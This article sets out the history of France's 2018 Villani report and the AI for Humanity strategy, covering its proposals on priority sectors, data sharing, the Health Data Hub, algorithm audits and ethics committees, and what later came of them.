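# The Villani report and France's "AI for Humanity" strategy of 2018

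## Commissioning the report and announcing the strategy

Cédric Villani's *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018), usually called the Villani report, is a set of proposals for French and European policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote it with a small team at the request of the French prime minister. On 29 March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron used it to launch a national strategy under the English name AI for Humanity, and promised €1.5 billion of public money by 2022. According to Villani, France was the second large country in western Europe to draw up such a strategy, after the United Kingdom.

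### The prime minister's commission

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the report from Villani in September 2017, four months after Macron's election. Villani sat in the National Assembly for Macron's party and had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2010. He was not an AI specialist, and he admits in his foreword that in the 1990s he "deeply underestimated" what AI would do. By the time he returned to the subject as a public lecturer, AI researchers were citing his work on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible.

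France already had a recent AI plan. Axelle Lemaire, minister for digital affairs under President François Hollande, had started an exercise called France IA, and its working groups gave Hollande their report in March 2017, weeks before he left office. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche listed Villani on that day's programme to give an introduction. Parliament also had a study, de Ganay and Gillot's *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017), which a deputy and a senator wrote for its joint office for assessing science and technology. Villani used both reports, along with work on the ethics of algorithms by the data protection authority, CNIL, and studies of employment by two advisory bodies.

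When Villani appeared before the parliamentary technology office on 5 April 2018, its chair, Senator Gérard Longuet, gave one reason for asking for another report so soon. According to *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018) of the Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques, he valued the new text because it went beyond the state of the art and opened up courses of action for government.

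Villani's core team had six members. Marc Schoenauer came from Inria, the national research institute for computer science, and Bertrand Rondepierre from the defence procurement agency. The other four (Yann Bonnet, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin) worked for the French Digital Council, which advises the government. They travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, London, Berlin, Zürich, Tel Aviv and Haifa, among other places. *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019) reports that they heard 450 people and that 1,600 took part in an online consultation run by the non-profit Parlement & Citoyens. Other counts of the people heard are 420 and 350.

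There were many hearings, but each guest had little time to speak. The technology writer Olivier Ezratty described the format in *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, a critique published on his blog, Opinions Libres, shortly after the launch. Guests came in groups of five to twenty for about two hours, and each had five to ten minutes to speak and answer questions.

The mission was meant to last four months. Villani told the parliamentary office that the complexity of the subject extended it to six, until 8 March 2018, and that the extra time let his team work quite closely with the government before the strategy came out. The report was therefore less of an outside opinion than the label "parliamentary mission" suggests. Ezratty saw this closeness to the government as an advantage. A decade earlier, a commission under the economist Jacques Attali, with Emmanuel Macron as rapporteur, had sent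 President Nicolas Sarkozy a long list of reforms, but Sarkozy did not act on some of them, especially those that upset established interests.

### Diagnosis

Villani begins by noting that French researchers had taken part in a major AI breakthrough and that French mathematics and computer science had an international reputation. But private firms, many of them foreign, were hiring researchers away from state laboratories every week. Too few students were training in AI and data science, and French scientific work often failed to become a product. Ezratty fairly objected that nobody had properly counted the departures, on which Villani's argument relies heavily.

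The other half of the diagnosis concerns data. Much of current AI learns from large collections of examples, and a handful of very large companies held most of the useful ones. Villani told the parliamentary office that American firms had reached this position because users all over the world supplied them with data and they had the money to hire the best-known researchers and buy the machines. China had started later, he said, but had a huge, uniform home market and a state whose interests matched those of its companies. He put the gap in hardware investment between the United States and all of Europe at several tens of billions of dollars.

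Villani concluded from this that France and Europe were in many respects already "cybercolonies", a term he credited to a 2013 parliamentary report by Catherine Morin-Desailly on whether the European Union was a colony of the digital world. The French education ministry had signed an agreement with Microsoft, and France's internal security service used software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA. Large French companies also often preferred a dominant foreign supplier to a local one. Villani argued that market forces alone would not protect political independence, so the state had to act. He wanted France and Europe to have a model of their own rather than a state-built "European Google".

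### What "meaningful" meant

In the French title, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, *sens* means both "direction" and "meaning", a double meaning lost in the English title. Villani explained the title to the parliamentary office in three ways: public policy should give direction to a field that had developed largely outside its reach, it should make sense of developments that can seem obscure or pointless, and someone had to explain AI to non-experts. The report also uses the word to warn that AI is not an end in itself, which is why it has chapters on jobs, ecology and inequality as well as on industry and research.

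The report has six parts:

1. On the economy, Villani wants companies and public bodies to share far more data, and the state to concentrate on health, the environment, transport and defence.
2. On research, he proposes a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, a supercomputer for their use and much better pay for young researchers.
3. On work, he asks for a public laboratory to anticipate changes in jobs and test responses, and for three times as many people trained in AI within three years.
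4. On ecology, he wants AI to serve environmental policy and to use less energy itself.
5. On ethics, he recommends expert audits of algorithms and a national ethics committee for digital technology.
6. On inclusion, he wants women to make up 40% of students on digital courses, and help for people whom digital services leave behind.

The Villani report gives no cost estimates. Villani told the parliamentary office that his team had made many calculations but deliberately left them out, because the budget lines differed so much in size that a total would have meant adding "cabbages to carrots". This is a reasonable defence, but the omission also left the government free to choose the budget figure.

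### Macron's speech at the Collège de France

The Collège de France, a public research institution in Paris, hosted the launch, a day of debates whose speakers included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Macron spoke last. (Some official pages date the speech to 30 March; the Collège's own record has the 29th.)

Cassard quotes the four axes Macron set out. The first was to strengthen the French AI "ecosystem", above all its talent, through a network for research and experiment. The second was to open up data so that French AI champions could emerge and grow. The third was to combine French and European public funding to speed up work in certain sectors, "from health to mobility". The fourth was to hold a political and ethical debate intended to produce common rules.

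Inria would coordinate a national research programme built around four or five institutes at university centres. Macron also promised to double the capacity for AI training in higher education and to fund individual chairs for leading researchers. He proposed an "IPCC" for AI, a world body of independent experts modelled on the UN's climate panel.

The €1.5 billion was to cover the presidential term, and nearly €400 million of it would pay for calls for projects and for challenges aimed at breakthrough innovation. Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* lists €500 million from private sources in addition to the €1.5 billion, while France Alumni's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in France* includes the private money in that sum. The first version is more likely, because Macron's office described the whole €1.5 billion as public funds in an AFP dispatch, ARY News' *France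 prepares 1.5 billion euro push to foster AI research* (2018), and the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur, de la Recherche et de l'Innovation later did the same.

Ezratty thought the €1.5 billion Macron was promising would probably come out of a €10 billion innovation fund that the government had already announced, so it might not be new money. Villani instead compared the promise with the previous plan, France IA, which had proposed the same amount over about ten years rather than Macron's five.

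Macron announced a "health data hub" and wider access to public data. PSA BDP's *Macron eyes AI at European level* (2018) also quotes him as hoping for a European debate on access to "massive private databases" for public-interest purposes. He promised tests of driverless cars, and Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy* lists rules that would let companies experiment in several industries among the strategy's pillars.

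Foreign companies timed their own announcements to coincide with the strategy's launch. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, would open a Paris laboratory with 15 researchers under Rémi Munos. Samsung planned a centre for 100 researchers under Luc Julia, a former head of Apple's Siri, and Fujitsu pledged $61 million over five years to expand its Paris centre. Synced's *France Pumps €1.5 Billion into AI in Bid to Catch Up*, which gives these details, also mentions €10 million from Facebook and a $30 million AI school from Microsoft, but does not make clear whether those two were announced that day. Villani said IBM had also made an announcement that day.

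### From report to speech

Macron adopted the report's research chapter most fully. Villani had asked for four to six institutes, and Macron announced four or five, with Inria as coordinator, a role the report had only hinted at. Macron's training target was lower. He aimed to double capacity, while Villani wanted to triple the number of people trained, although the two targets do not measure quite the same thing.

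Villani and Macron differed on pay. Villani had called for doubling salaries in the early stages of a research career "at the very least", and warned that otherwise the supply of young graduates willing to enter public research would dry up. Macron accepted this concern in his speech. Campus France quotes him as saying that French researchers were attractive partly because they were "cheaper than many others", and that the pool might run dry. But neither Campus France nor Cassard records any promise to double salaries. Macron instead offered the programme of chairs, modelled on Make Our Planet Great Again, his earlier scheme for attracting climate researchers. A chair rewards a selected individual without changing the pay scale. Ezratty wrote that the government did not want to open "Pandora's box", presumably because every other discipline would have asked for the same increase.

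The four axes, as Cassard quotes them, omit ecology, employment and inclusion, to which the report devotes whole chapters. Villani told the parliamentary office that the €1.5 billion covered research, defence and part of the research and development in certain sectors, and that money for training might follow after talks with the labour ministry. A week after the speech, the government had not yet decided whether his proposed national ethics committee would be a new body or an extra chamber of the existing bioethics committee.

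Macron gave his own reasons, some of which resembled Villani's, in an interview with the American magazine *WIRED*, which Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) summarises. He argued that AI could "totally dismantle our national cohesion", and that it mattered who led in AI because Europe differed from the other big players on values such as privacy. He gave the example of medical records, which could transform care but which private companies could also abuse. He thought it useless to block the technology, which he expected to destroy some jobs in the short run and create others elsewhere.

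Macron also expected citizens to reject the innovation altogether if the state did not deal with bias from the start. His two tests of success were an AI ecosystem that was "number one in Europe", in fields such as mobility, defence, healthcare and financial technology, and a majority of French people who understood and endorsed the change. The fields he listed included three of Villani's four priority sectors, but not the environment. Macron was more cautious about driverless cars than his announcements suggested, calling it "pure imagination" that they would run with no human to make the critical choices.

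### First reactions

Syntec Numérique, the trade body for software and IT services companies, welcomed the strategy in *Annonces du Président de la République sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), citing the research effort, the data policy, the training and the spread of AI through the economy. It did not list ethics among its reasons for approval. Its president, Godefroy de Bentzmann, called Macron's personal involvement a strong signal. The statement also forecast that AI would double French growth by 2035, but gave no source.

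Others welcomed the emphasis on ethics for commercial reasons. Snips, a French start-up, expected French and European companies to stand out through AI that respected privacy. Ezratty reports, however, that Antoine Petit, head of the national research centre CNRS, warned the conference against becoming "specialists in ethics" while the Chinese and Americans became specialists in business, and that the audience applauded loudly. In answer to this kind of concern, Villani told the parliamentary office that people who distrust a system will not share their data with it, and that without shared data there is little AI to sell. He also cited Canada, where he believed a public commitment to ethics had helped to attract investors. These arguments suggest that ethics is compatible with business, but they do not address Petit's concern by showing that ethics wins markets.

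Ezratty wrote that the French figures looked ridiculous next to the $15 billion announced by the Chinese company Alibaba. He then largely withdrew the criticism, because much of Alibaba's money was a reserve for buying other companies. The fair comparison was with public spending elsewhere in Europe, and by that measure France did well. Villani made the same European comparison and added that France could not hold its rank without Europe. The €1.5 billion over five years was still far too little to close the hardware gap Villani had described.

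Ezratty's main complaint was about industry. He counted 113 of the report's 135 proposals as dealing with the use of AI or its market inside France, but argued that a company needs a large, uniform market to become a world leader. He found no explanation of how French start-ups would sell abroad, and he thought selling to the state, which Villani wanted to encourage, was the most dangerous trap for a start-up. In his view, researchers had benefited more from the hearings than entrepreneurs, some of whom found none of their suggestions in the report. He also thought the state was planning to buy defence technology with little regard for France's position as a large arms exporter.

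The report does cover industry in its first and longest part, which sets out an economic policy with proposals on public purchasing, innovation prizes and the temporary easing of regulations for trials. But at the April hearing, the deputy Marie-Noëlle Battistel also questioned its treatment of industry, saying that it had much on data and less on software, and that AI could not prosper without a strong industry. Villani answered that algorithms circulate freely among researchers, so most of the added value lies in data and experiments. He cited a medical study in which the quality of the database had affected the results far more than the choice of algorithm. On industry itself, he suggested an alliance with Germany and Italy on robotics. Ezratty had already dismissed a Franco-German alliance, arguing that German robot makers hardly needed French help.

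Alain Prochiantz, head of the Collège de France, wanted the money to go to other sciences as well as AI. He told the conference that most of what Villani wrote about hiring young researchers applied to all of French science, and that France spent 2.25% of its national income on research and development while many countries had passed 3%.

The most awkward exchange was about the foreign laboratories. A member of the public asked Villani, through the hearing's online platform, how France could lead while making it easy for American and Asian giants to settle there. Villani saw no contradiction. He argued that their interest proved France had talent, and that protectionism would waste it. However, he conceded that fellow researchers were afraid, and that the new laboratories would drain public research of people unless conditions there improved. This was the brain drain he had already diagnosed,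 except that the researchers would now be leaving for laboratories in Paris. Macron's announcements did not include the pay rise Villani had proposed to counter it.

At the same hearing, Claude de Ganay, who co-wrote the 2017 parliamentary study, asked that the parliamentary office monitor how the strategy was carried out, especially its funding, and Villani agreed.

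## Choosing four sectors and opening up data

Villani wanted the state to concentrate its limited money on sectors where French and European industry could hope to compete with the largest foreign companies. He chose health, transport and mobility, the environment, and defence and security. Other sectors would get cheap experiments until they were ready for more support.

### Seven criteria

Villani looked for seven things in a priority sector:

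1. Impact: AI should transform the sector, for the economy and for the public interest.
2. Ecosystem: strong public and private organisations should already be active in it.
3. "Initial fuel": it should have something to start from at once, such as data, practical uses, expertise or flexible rules.
4. Finance and resources: it should be able to attract public and private money, and staff.
5. Markets: its companies should be able to sell in France and abroad.
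6. Transfer: its technology should move easily into other fields.
7. State impetus: it should need a strong initial push from the state.

Banking and insurance would probably pass the first six tests, since they have plenty of data, money and customers. Villani left them out because of the seventh. Private firms were already developing AI there and told his team they did not want the state involved.

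Villani did not score any sector against the criteria, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced his choice. In an exchange published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of the public asked him why education was not on the list. The question was fair, because the state runs most French schools and no sector depends more on its initiative. The French edition, Villani (2018), has five sector chapters that the English edition lacks, on education, health, agriculture, transport, and defence and security. Education and agriculture therefore got detailed plans despite being outside the chosen four, while the environment was covered only in the report's general part on ecology.

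### Challenges, platforms and sandboxes

Villani thought that the people working in these sectors mostly wanted AI, but that their organisations hindered them. Departments withheld their data because they feared losing control of it, and purchasing rules suited projects with fixed specifications. He proposed three tools to deal with these obstacles.

One proposal in the Villani report was to set challenges for each sector. A committee of officials, companies, professionals and researchers in each sector would choose broad long-term goals, such as the early detection of disease or zero-emission transport in cities. The goals would not name a technology, because it might soon be obsolete. The state would also run shorter contests with measurable targets and large cash prizes, for instance to prevent infections caught in hospital or to detect cyberattacks as they happen.

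The model for the contests was DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, whose races for driverless vehicles in the 2000s offered prizes of up to $2 million. DARPA's programme directors are experts who serve for three to five years and make decisions alone. They pay three to five teams to work on the same problem and can stop a project at any time. Villani wrote that success rates as low as 10% should not frighten anyone. He did not want to copy the agency outright, because France had neither its budget nor the same close ties between the armed forces and industry. He also expected resistance from a French administrative culture in which public money must produce guaranteed results.

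Purchasing rules were a more practical obstacle. A public body that had paid for a research trial and liked the result had to reopen competition before it could buy the finished product, and often ended up buying nothing. Villani suggested making the contest the first stage of a purchasing contract, so that the state could buy directly from the winner.

The second tool was a shared platform for each sector. It would bring together data, software and computing power, and give researchers, companies and public bodies different levels of access. They could also offer their own services through it. Villani borrowed the idea from American and Chinese internet companies, which grew by letting outsiders build on their systems. He warned that a dominant private company would capture the value in each sector if the state did not act first.

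The third tool was the sandbox, which gives a company temporary relief from certain rules, help in complying with the rest, and a real setting, such as a hospital, in which to test its product. Villani wanted a single application form and a three-month limit, after which an application would count as approved if the regulator had not replied. This is reasonable for a drone trial, but the French edition also applies it to requests to experiment with patients' data, where an overworked regulator could approve a risky project by failing to answer.

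Villani treated transport as a European matter, because carmakers need a large market and common standards. A driverless car must cope with every season and with local habits, so no manufacturer can collect enough driving data alone. Sharing test scenarios would also give manufacturers a common standard to point to after an accident. He proposed that France allow, from 2022, cars that drive themselves while the driver stands ready to take over and, from 2028, cars that need no driver in some situations. France met the first date with a 2021 decree that changed the highway code with effect from September 2022.

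In defence and security, much of the data cannot leave state control, so it is harder for outside companies to train systems on it. The market is also too small for many of them to grow on military orders alone, so Villani wanted technology that could be used for both military and civilian purposes. His first examples were modest, such as sorting calls to the emergency services. He added that Parliament and the public had to examine the risk of mass surveillance in this sector more than in others.

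### Five proposals on data

Villani meant his data policy to support everything else. He argued that the big platforms had already won the contest for personal data, but that the contest for specialised data from industry, hospitals and transport was still open. He made five main proposals, and the European Union has since passed laws on the subject of each.

Villani cited a 2017 study in which about 90% of businesses said they did not share data with other businesses. To help companies pool data, he wanted the state to act as a trusted third party that would bring them together, draft standard contracts with CNIL's help and encourage trusts to manage shared collections. In the United States, airlines already sent data on domestic flights to a federal statistics office, which combined the data and returned the results to the airlines for planning. A French transport network, La Fabrique des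 Mobilités, let members use its pool only if they contributed to it.

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, sets rules for neutral intermediaries of this kind. These intermediaries can be private companies, and using them is voluntary. The Act therefore makes pooling data safer, but companies that profit from keeping their data to themselves have no new reason to share it.

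**Data of public interest** are data that a private company holds and that the law may require it to share because they serve a public purpose. French law already imposed such duties on some companies, including those that run public services under contract. Villani wanted to extend these duties to motorway camera footage, for training driverless cars, and electricity meter readings, for managing demand.

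Villani rejected a general duty for companies to share data. An official review in 2015 had found no definition of public interest that would work in every sector, and had raised concerns about freedom of enterprise. Villani also saw a risk that companies would stop collecting data if they had to give them away, and that the internet giants would benefit most from opened data. He preferred to decide case by case whether only public authorities should see the data or other companies too, taking account of the cost to the company.

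Villani hoped that the EU would settle the terms when it revised its rules on public sector information. The resulting Open Data Directive of 2019 covers public bodies and some public companies, but not private ones. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, comes closer to what Villani wanted. It obliges companies to give data to public authorities that can show an "exceptional need", such as an emergency, but does not open those data to competitors. It also gives users of connected machines a right to the data they generate, which partly addresses a worry in Villani's agriculture chapter that foreign makers of farm equipment were dictating terms to farmers. In its digital omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting authorities demand company data only in public emergencies, which would move the law further from Villani's aims.

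**Text and data mining** means using software to find patterns in large collections of texts or data. The software usually has to copy the collection first. In 2018, a French researcher who had paid to read a publisher's articles still needed permission to copy them for analysis. A French law of 2016 had created a copyright exception for public research, but the government had not issued the decree needed to apply it. Britain, Germany and Japan already had working exceptions. Villani asked for France to have one immediately, and for a debate on extending it to journalists and businesses.

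The EU's copyright directive of 2019, which France wrote into its own law in 2021, went further than Villani had asked. It lets research organisations mine anything they can lawfully read, and lets everyone else do the same unless the rights holder has opted out. Both exceptions remain in force, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting the opt-outs. Many authors and publishers deny that legislators meant the second exception to cover training generative AI, which was hardly discussed in the debates of 2018.

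Villani proposed that citizens donate their data to public projects, using the right to portability in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was about to take effect. That right lets people retrieve the data they have given to one service and take them to another. Patients could help a research institute train a diagnostic system, or residents could give their travel data to the mayor to improve traffic. The scheme would put no new duty on companies.

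The Data Governance Act adopted the same idea under the name "data altruism" and created a register of approved organisations, but few have joined it. One difficulty is that each donor has to take the trouble to retrieve and transfer the data. Those who do are unlikely to resemble the whole population, which matters if the data are to train a medical system. (Villani's separate ideas on ecological data and on collective rights over data belong to his ecological and ethical proposals.)

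**Transfers outside Europe.** Villani opposed trade agreements that would guarantee the free flow of data across borders, because Europe would then lose the power to restrict it. He also thought Privacy Shield, the agreement under which companies sent personal data to the United States, was too weak to be more than a stopgap. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020, and the Data Privacy Framework replaced it in 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French deputy, challenged the new framework before the EU's General Court, lost in September 2025 and appealed.

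### Results in the sectors

*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), an evaluation by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, found that the first phase of the strategy, from 2018 to 2022, addressed only some of the issues identified at the launch. Progress was less clear in defence and security, public services and the wider economy than in research. The government did little or nothing on some priorities, including support for the industries that AI would affect most.

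In the Challenges IA contests, a company or public body set a problem and supplied data, and start-ups competed for public money to solve it. The sponsors adopted the technology in about one case in ten. Villani was willing to accept the same success rate from a French DARPA, but nine failures for each success are easier to justify at DARPA, which attempts things that might change a whole industry. The rate is less impressive for Challenges IA because the sponsors had chosen their own problems and supplied their own data.

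The government also launched two "grands défis" (grand challenges) in AI, one on improving medical diagnosis and the other on making AI systems secure and reliable enough to certify. These were closer to the long-term goals Villani had in mind, although the second was not specific to one sector. The second challenge led to Confiance.ai, a programme in which Airbus, Renault, Thales and others developed methods for building trustworthy AI into industrial products. The Cour des comptes judged that France had made real progress on trustworthy AI by the second phase of the strategy.

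Medical AI has had more trouble finding buyers. The Health Data Hub (2025) reported in a strategy for AI and health data that publicly funded projects regularly had fragile business models, particularly when the benefits went to the whole health system and not just to the buyer. A hospital may have no reason to pay for a tool that mostly saves money elsewhere. Villani's challenges and platforms were designed to help companies develop such products, but they do little to settle who pays for them afterwards.

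The main defence project was ARTEMIS.IA, a platform for analysing very large volumes of military data. The ministry of the armed forces ordered it from French companies, which addressed Villani's fear that France would have to hand such work to a foreign supplier, as its internal security service had done with Palantir. But the ministry had started the project in 2017, before his report, so it is weak evidence that his sector policy had influence.

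### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub tested more of Villani's ideas than any other project. France already had a national health data system with 20 billion lines of records covering 99% of the population. Researchers had used French hospital records from 2008 to 2013 to link heavy drinking to a threefold risk of dementia. But administrators had built the system to handle reimbursements, and Villani found it unsuited to AI for three reasons. Safeguards against identifying patients made it hard to follow one person's treatment over time. Researchers had to describe their aims and methods in advance, which exploratory work does not always allow. And the hardware and software were not made for research. He proposed a new platform that would eventually replace the core of the system and add genetic, clinical and hospital data.

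Parliament created the Hub in a law of 24 July 2019. On 17 March 2026, its interim director, Laurent Vilboeuf, spoke to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence, chaired by Latombe. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 6* (2026), he traced the Hub to a 2019 report on AI and health data by Villani and Senator Longuet, but Macron had already announced it at the launch in March 2018.

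The Hub ran its platform on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, against Villani's advice. Villani had argued that European companies should provide the infrastructure for AI, and had named the French firm OVH as the only one that seemed able to compete internationally. He had also suggested that a store of citizens' health data might count as a vital interest of the state, which would have allowed the government to favour a European supplier.

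CNIL warned from the start that Microsoft, as an American company, might have to obey American demands for data held in Europe. Opponents of the arrangement asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend it. The judge refused on 13 October 2020. He accepted that nobody could rule out a request from the American authorities, but weighed this against the value of the data for research during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Hub had to strengthen its safeguards with Microsoft under CNIL's supervision.

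The Hub has substantial safeguards. Vilboeuf told the inquiry that it replaces patients' identities with codes twice, encrypts stored data, lets only its own staff run the platform and can refuse access to Microsoft's engineers. Researchers work in a secure space and can take out only anonymous results. But Vilboeuf could not answer when the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether the data stayed encrypted while Azure was processing them. Encrypting stored data gives much less protection if the host can read the data while they are in use.

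Vilboeuf was more worried that Microsoft could stop supplying updates, starting with security updates, either by its own decision or under political pressure. Encryption does not address this danger. This is the stronger sovereignty objection because it does not depend on anyone wanting to read French medical records.

The government promised Parliament that the Hub would leave Azure within 18 months, but it missed that deadline. In January 2022 the Hub withdrew its application to CNIL for permission to hold a copy of the main national database. Without that copy, it still depended on the national health insurance fund for extracts and could not replace the old system as Villani had intended.

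In the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing, Chatelain cites the audit court's view that the obstacles linked to hosting on Azure also had a large financial impact: the Hub had expected a return of €54 million on its investment and had achieved about €500,000. Vilboeuf disputed the figure, saying that the Hub had supplied very different ones and that it was hard to put a monetary value on treatment avoided or lives saved. He reported about 250 projects under way and some 30 completed, but admitted that researchers still waited too long for data and that the quarrel over Microsoft had damaged relations with hospitals and research bodies.

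A small risk of foreign access was a good reason to look for another host, but the years of waiting also prevented some research. The danger of a cut-off is harder to weigh against that lost research, and it grew as more projects came to depend on the platform. Successive governments neither moved quickly nor defended the choice of Azure, so they got little of the benefit while keeping the risk. Azure cost about €10.5 million before tax from 2019 to February 2026, and consultants, mainly from Capgemini, cost roughly another €10 million.

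In July 2025 the Hub opened a tender for an interim copy of the insurance fund's database on a separate system. It later abandoned the tender. The interim system would not have been ready until May 2027, and the state's digital directorate had pointed out that the cloud market now offered more. The Hub concluded that it could move the whole platform in about the same time and for less money. On 9 February 2026 it invited offers through the state's central purchasing body, looking for a supplier protected from foreign laws.

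Latombe asked why this had suddenly become possible, when an official study a year and a half earlier had found that no French supplier could meet the Hub's needs. He suspected that French and American companies had not been asked the same questions. Vilboeuf replied that the market had matured quickly, and promised to find out how the study had been done. With the tender still open, he would not say whether he would accept a French-owned cloud that runs on American technology, such as Bleu or S3NS. Such a supplier would offer more protection against American legal demands, but the Hub would still need American updates.

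Vilboeuf planned to choose a supplier by mid-April 2026 and to move the data at the end of the year or early in 2027. Latombe said that even if the Hub kept to this timetable, it would be more than three years late.

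## Setting ethical and ecological conditions

The dispute over the Health Data Hub was about who could access the data. The Villani report's chapter on ethics covers a later stage, when AI systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from the police. Its chapter on ecology covers the energy and materials these systems use.

### The black box and how to audit it

Villani traced many ethical worries about AI to the "black box" problem. People can see a system's inputs and outputs, but not why one led to the other. In older software a programmer writes the rules, so a bank can say which rule made it refuse a loan. Nobody can write pixel-by-pixel rules for telling cats from dogs, so a deep neural network learns the task from examples. It does this by adjusting hundreds of thousands or even millions of numbers (hundreds of billions in the largest models today), and no one can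 follow a decision through all of them. Simpler methods, such as decision trees, were easier to explain but usually less accurate.

Villani wanted the state to fund research on more explainable models, clearer interfaces and what people accept as a satisfactory explanation, the same three subjects as a 2016 DARPA programme. The Confiance.ai programme later took up part of this work. Outsiders can also test a system without understanding how it works, and Villani's main proposal relied on this kind of testing.

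Villani proposed a body of certified public experts who would audit algorithms and databases for courts, regulators and the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman. To check a recruitment site for sex discrimination, they would submit a very large number of CVs from men and women with the same career paths, representative of the job seekers the site targets, and compare the interviews and salaries offered. The law could require the site to open an interface for testing with huge numbers of artificial users. Because the candidates differ only in sex, the comparison can expose discrimination from either the algorithm or its training data, but it would not show which of the two caused it. It would also miss any bias the auditors had not thought to test for.

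Auditors would also have to decide what counts as fair. Villani does not discuss this difficulty, although his main example raises it. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

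Both statements can be true. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another, and that in each group the program flags 60% of reoffenders and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who do not reoffend, or 40%. In the second it wrongly flags 8 of 80, or 10%. An audit can report both measures, but legislators or judges have to choose between them.

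France still has nothing quite like the certified auditors Villani proposed. The nearest equivalent is PEReN, a government unit created in 2020 whose data scientists help regulators and ministries study online platforms. A person who suspects discrimination cannot turn to it directly. PEReN is also weak evidence of Villani's influence, because CNIL had already proposed a national platform for auditing algorithms in December 2017, in a report that he praised.

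The ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, has managed without such auditors in at least one case. In 2025 it found that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements discriminated indirectly by sex. The campaign group Global Witness had placed advertisements and recorded who saw them, a method close to Villani's CV test. Villani had wanted public money, engineers and legal help for associations and journalists who did such work, because few in France could match ProPublica's five full-time experts. EU law has since done more to provide access to data than to fund this work. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but it does not cover banks or employers.

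### Duties, training and group actions

The GDPR already required some organisations to assess privacy risks before processing personal data. Villani wanted a matching "discrimination impact assessment", with free software to help smaller developers.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes close to Villani's proposal. Makers of high-risk systems, including tools for recruitment and credit scoring, must check their training data for bias and make human oversight possible. Public bodies, providers of public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance must assess the effects of such systems on fundamental rights before using them. Private employers that use recruitment tools do not have to make this assessment, although recruitment was Villani's example. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. Villani's proposal preceded the Act, but French ideas were one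 of many contributions to the years of European negotiation that produced it.

Villani also saw a gap in data protection law, which protects identifiable individuals. Police can still use statistics that name nobody to send more patrols to some neighbourhoods than to others, and Amazon can do the same with couriers. He called for collective rights over data, but his concrete proposal was the narrower one of letting victims receive compensation through group actions, which associations could already bring to stop a misuse of personal data.

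Parliament made that change in June 2018, in a bill it was already debating when Villani published his report. An April 2025 law applying an EU directive replaced France's separate group actions with a single procedure covering all kinds of harm. The report had little influence on either law. Both still leave a gap, because a neighbourhood with too many patrols may have no residents who can prove a personal loss.

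Villani found almost no ethics in engineering and computing courses. He wanted students to learn to recognise moral problems that the law does not settle, such as whether the designers of a recommendation system should try to show people a wider range of views. He also suggested that computer scientists take law as a second subject and that lawyers take computer science. In 2025 the Cour des comptes found that efforts to strengthen specialist AI training in higher education were beginning to show results, but that France was still late in adapting education and adult training more broadly to AI.

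### Police and weapons

Police forces can use prediction to map where crime is likely or to score individuals. Villani feared that officers and judges would follow the software because they would have to justify any departure from it. He wanted citizens to know their rights, a person to be accountable at every stage, and a debate on whether some decisions should never be left to machines, but he did not ask for a ban. Since 1978, French law had forbidden courts to base a decision solely on an automated profile of someone's personality.

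Judges have strengthened these limits more than the report did. In June 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, ruled that public authorities may not base a decision about a person solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without human control. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, which partly addresses Villani's worry about people who merely follow the machine. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime, though crime maps remain legal.

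Villani stayed close to the government's position on weapons. He argued that humans should remain responsible for lethal force, but that France should not give up advanced systems while its competitors built them. He thought nobody could draw a clear line between autonomous weapons and others, so he suggested a scale of autonomy. He also wanted an observatory to watch for the spread of autonomous weapons, because anyone with a grounding in AI could adapt civilian technology into weapons.

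The armed forces ministry set up its own ethics committee in January 2020. In 2021 the committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. Villani, however, had wanted a civilian committee to advise on this subject. The AI Act exempts military systems, and the UN talks that France started in 2013 had not produced a treaty by late 2026.

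### The national ethics committee

Villani's influence is clearest in the civilian committee. He wanted a digital counterpart to the CCNE, which has advised on medicine and biology since 1983. Ministers, Parliament and universities could consult the new body, which could also choose its own subjects and would organise public debate.

The prime minister launched a pilot committee under the CCNE in December 2019. According to the CCNEN's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), it produced nine opinions on subjects such as driverless vehicles, facial recognition and generative AI. It wrote some of them jointly with the CCNE, as Villani had suggested. A decree of 23 May 2024 then created a permanent committee, the CCNEN.

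The new committee had no ordinary members for nearly 16 months, until the government named all twenty in September 2025 (CCNEN, *Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination de ses membres*, 2025). The members are unpaid and work independently of the institutions that proposed them, but ministers propose seven of them, and only two seats go to civil society. Villani had wanted more openness and had suggested copying the CCNE's panels of representative citizens.

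### Setting aside existential threats

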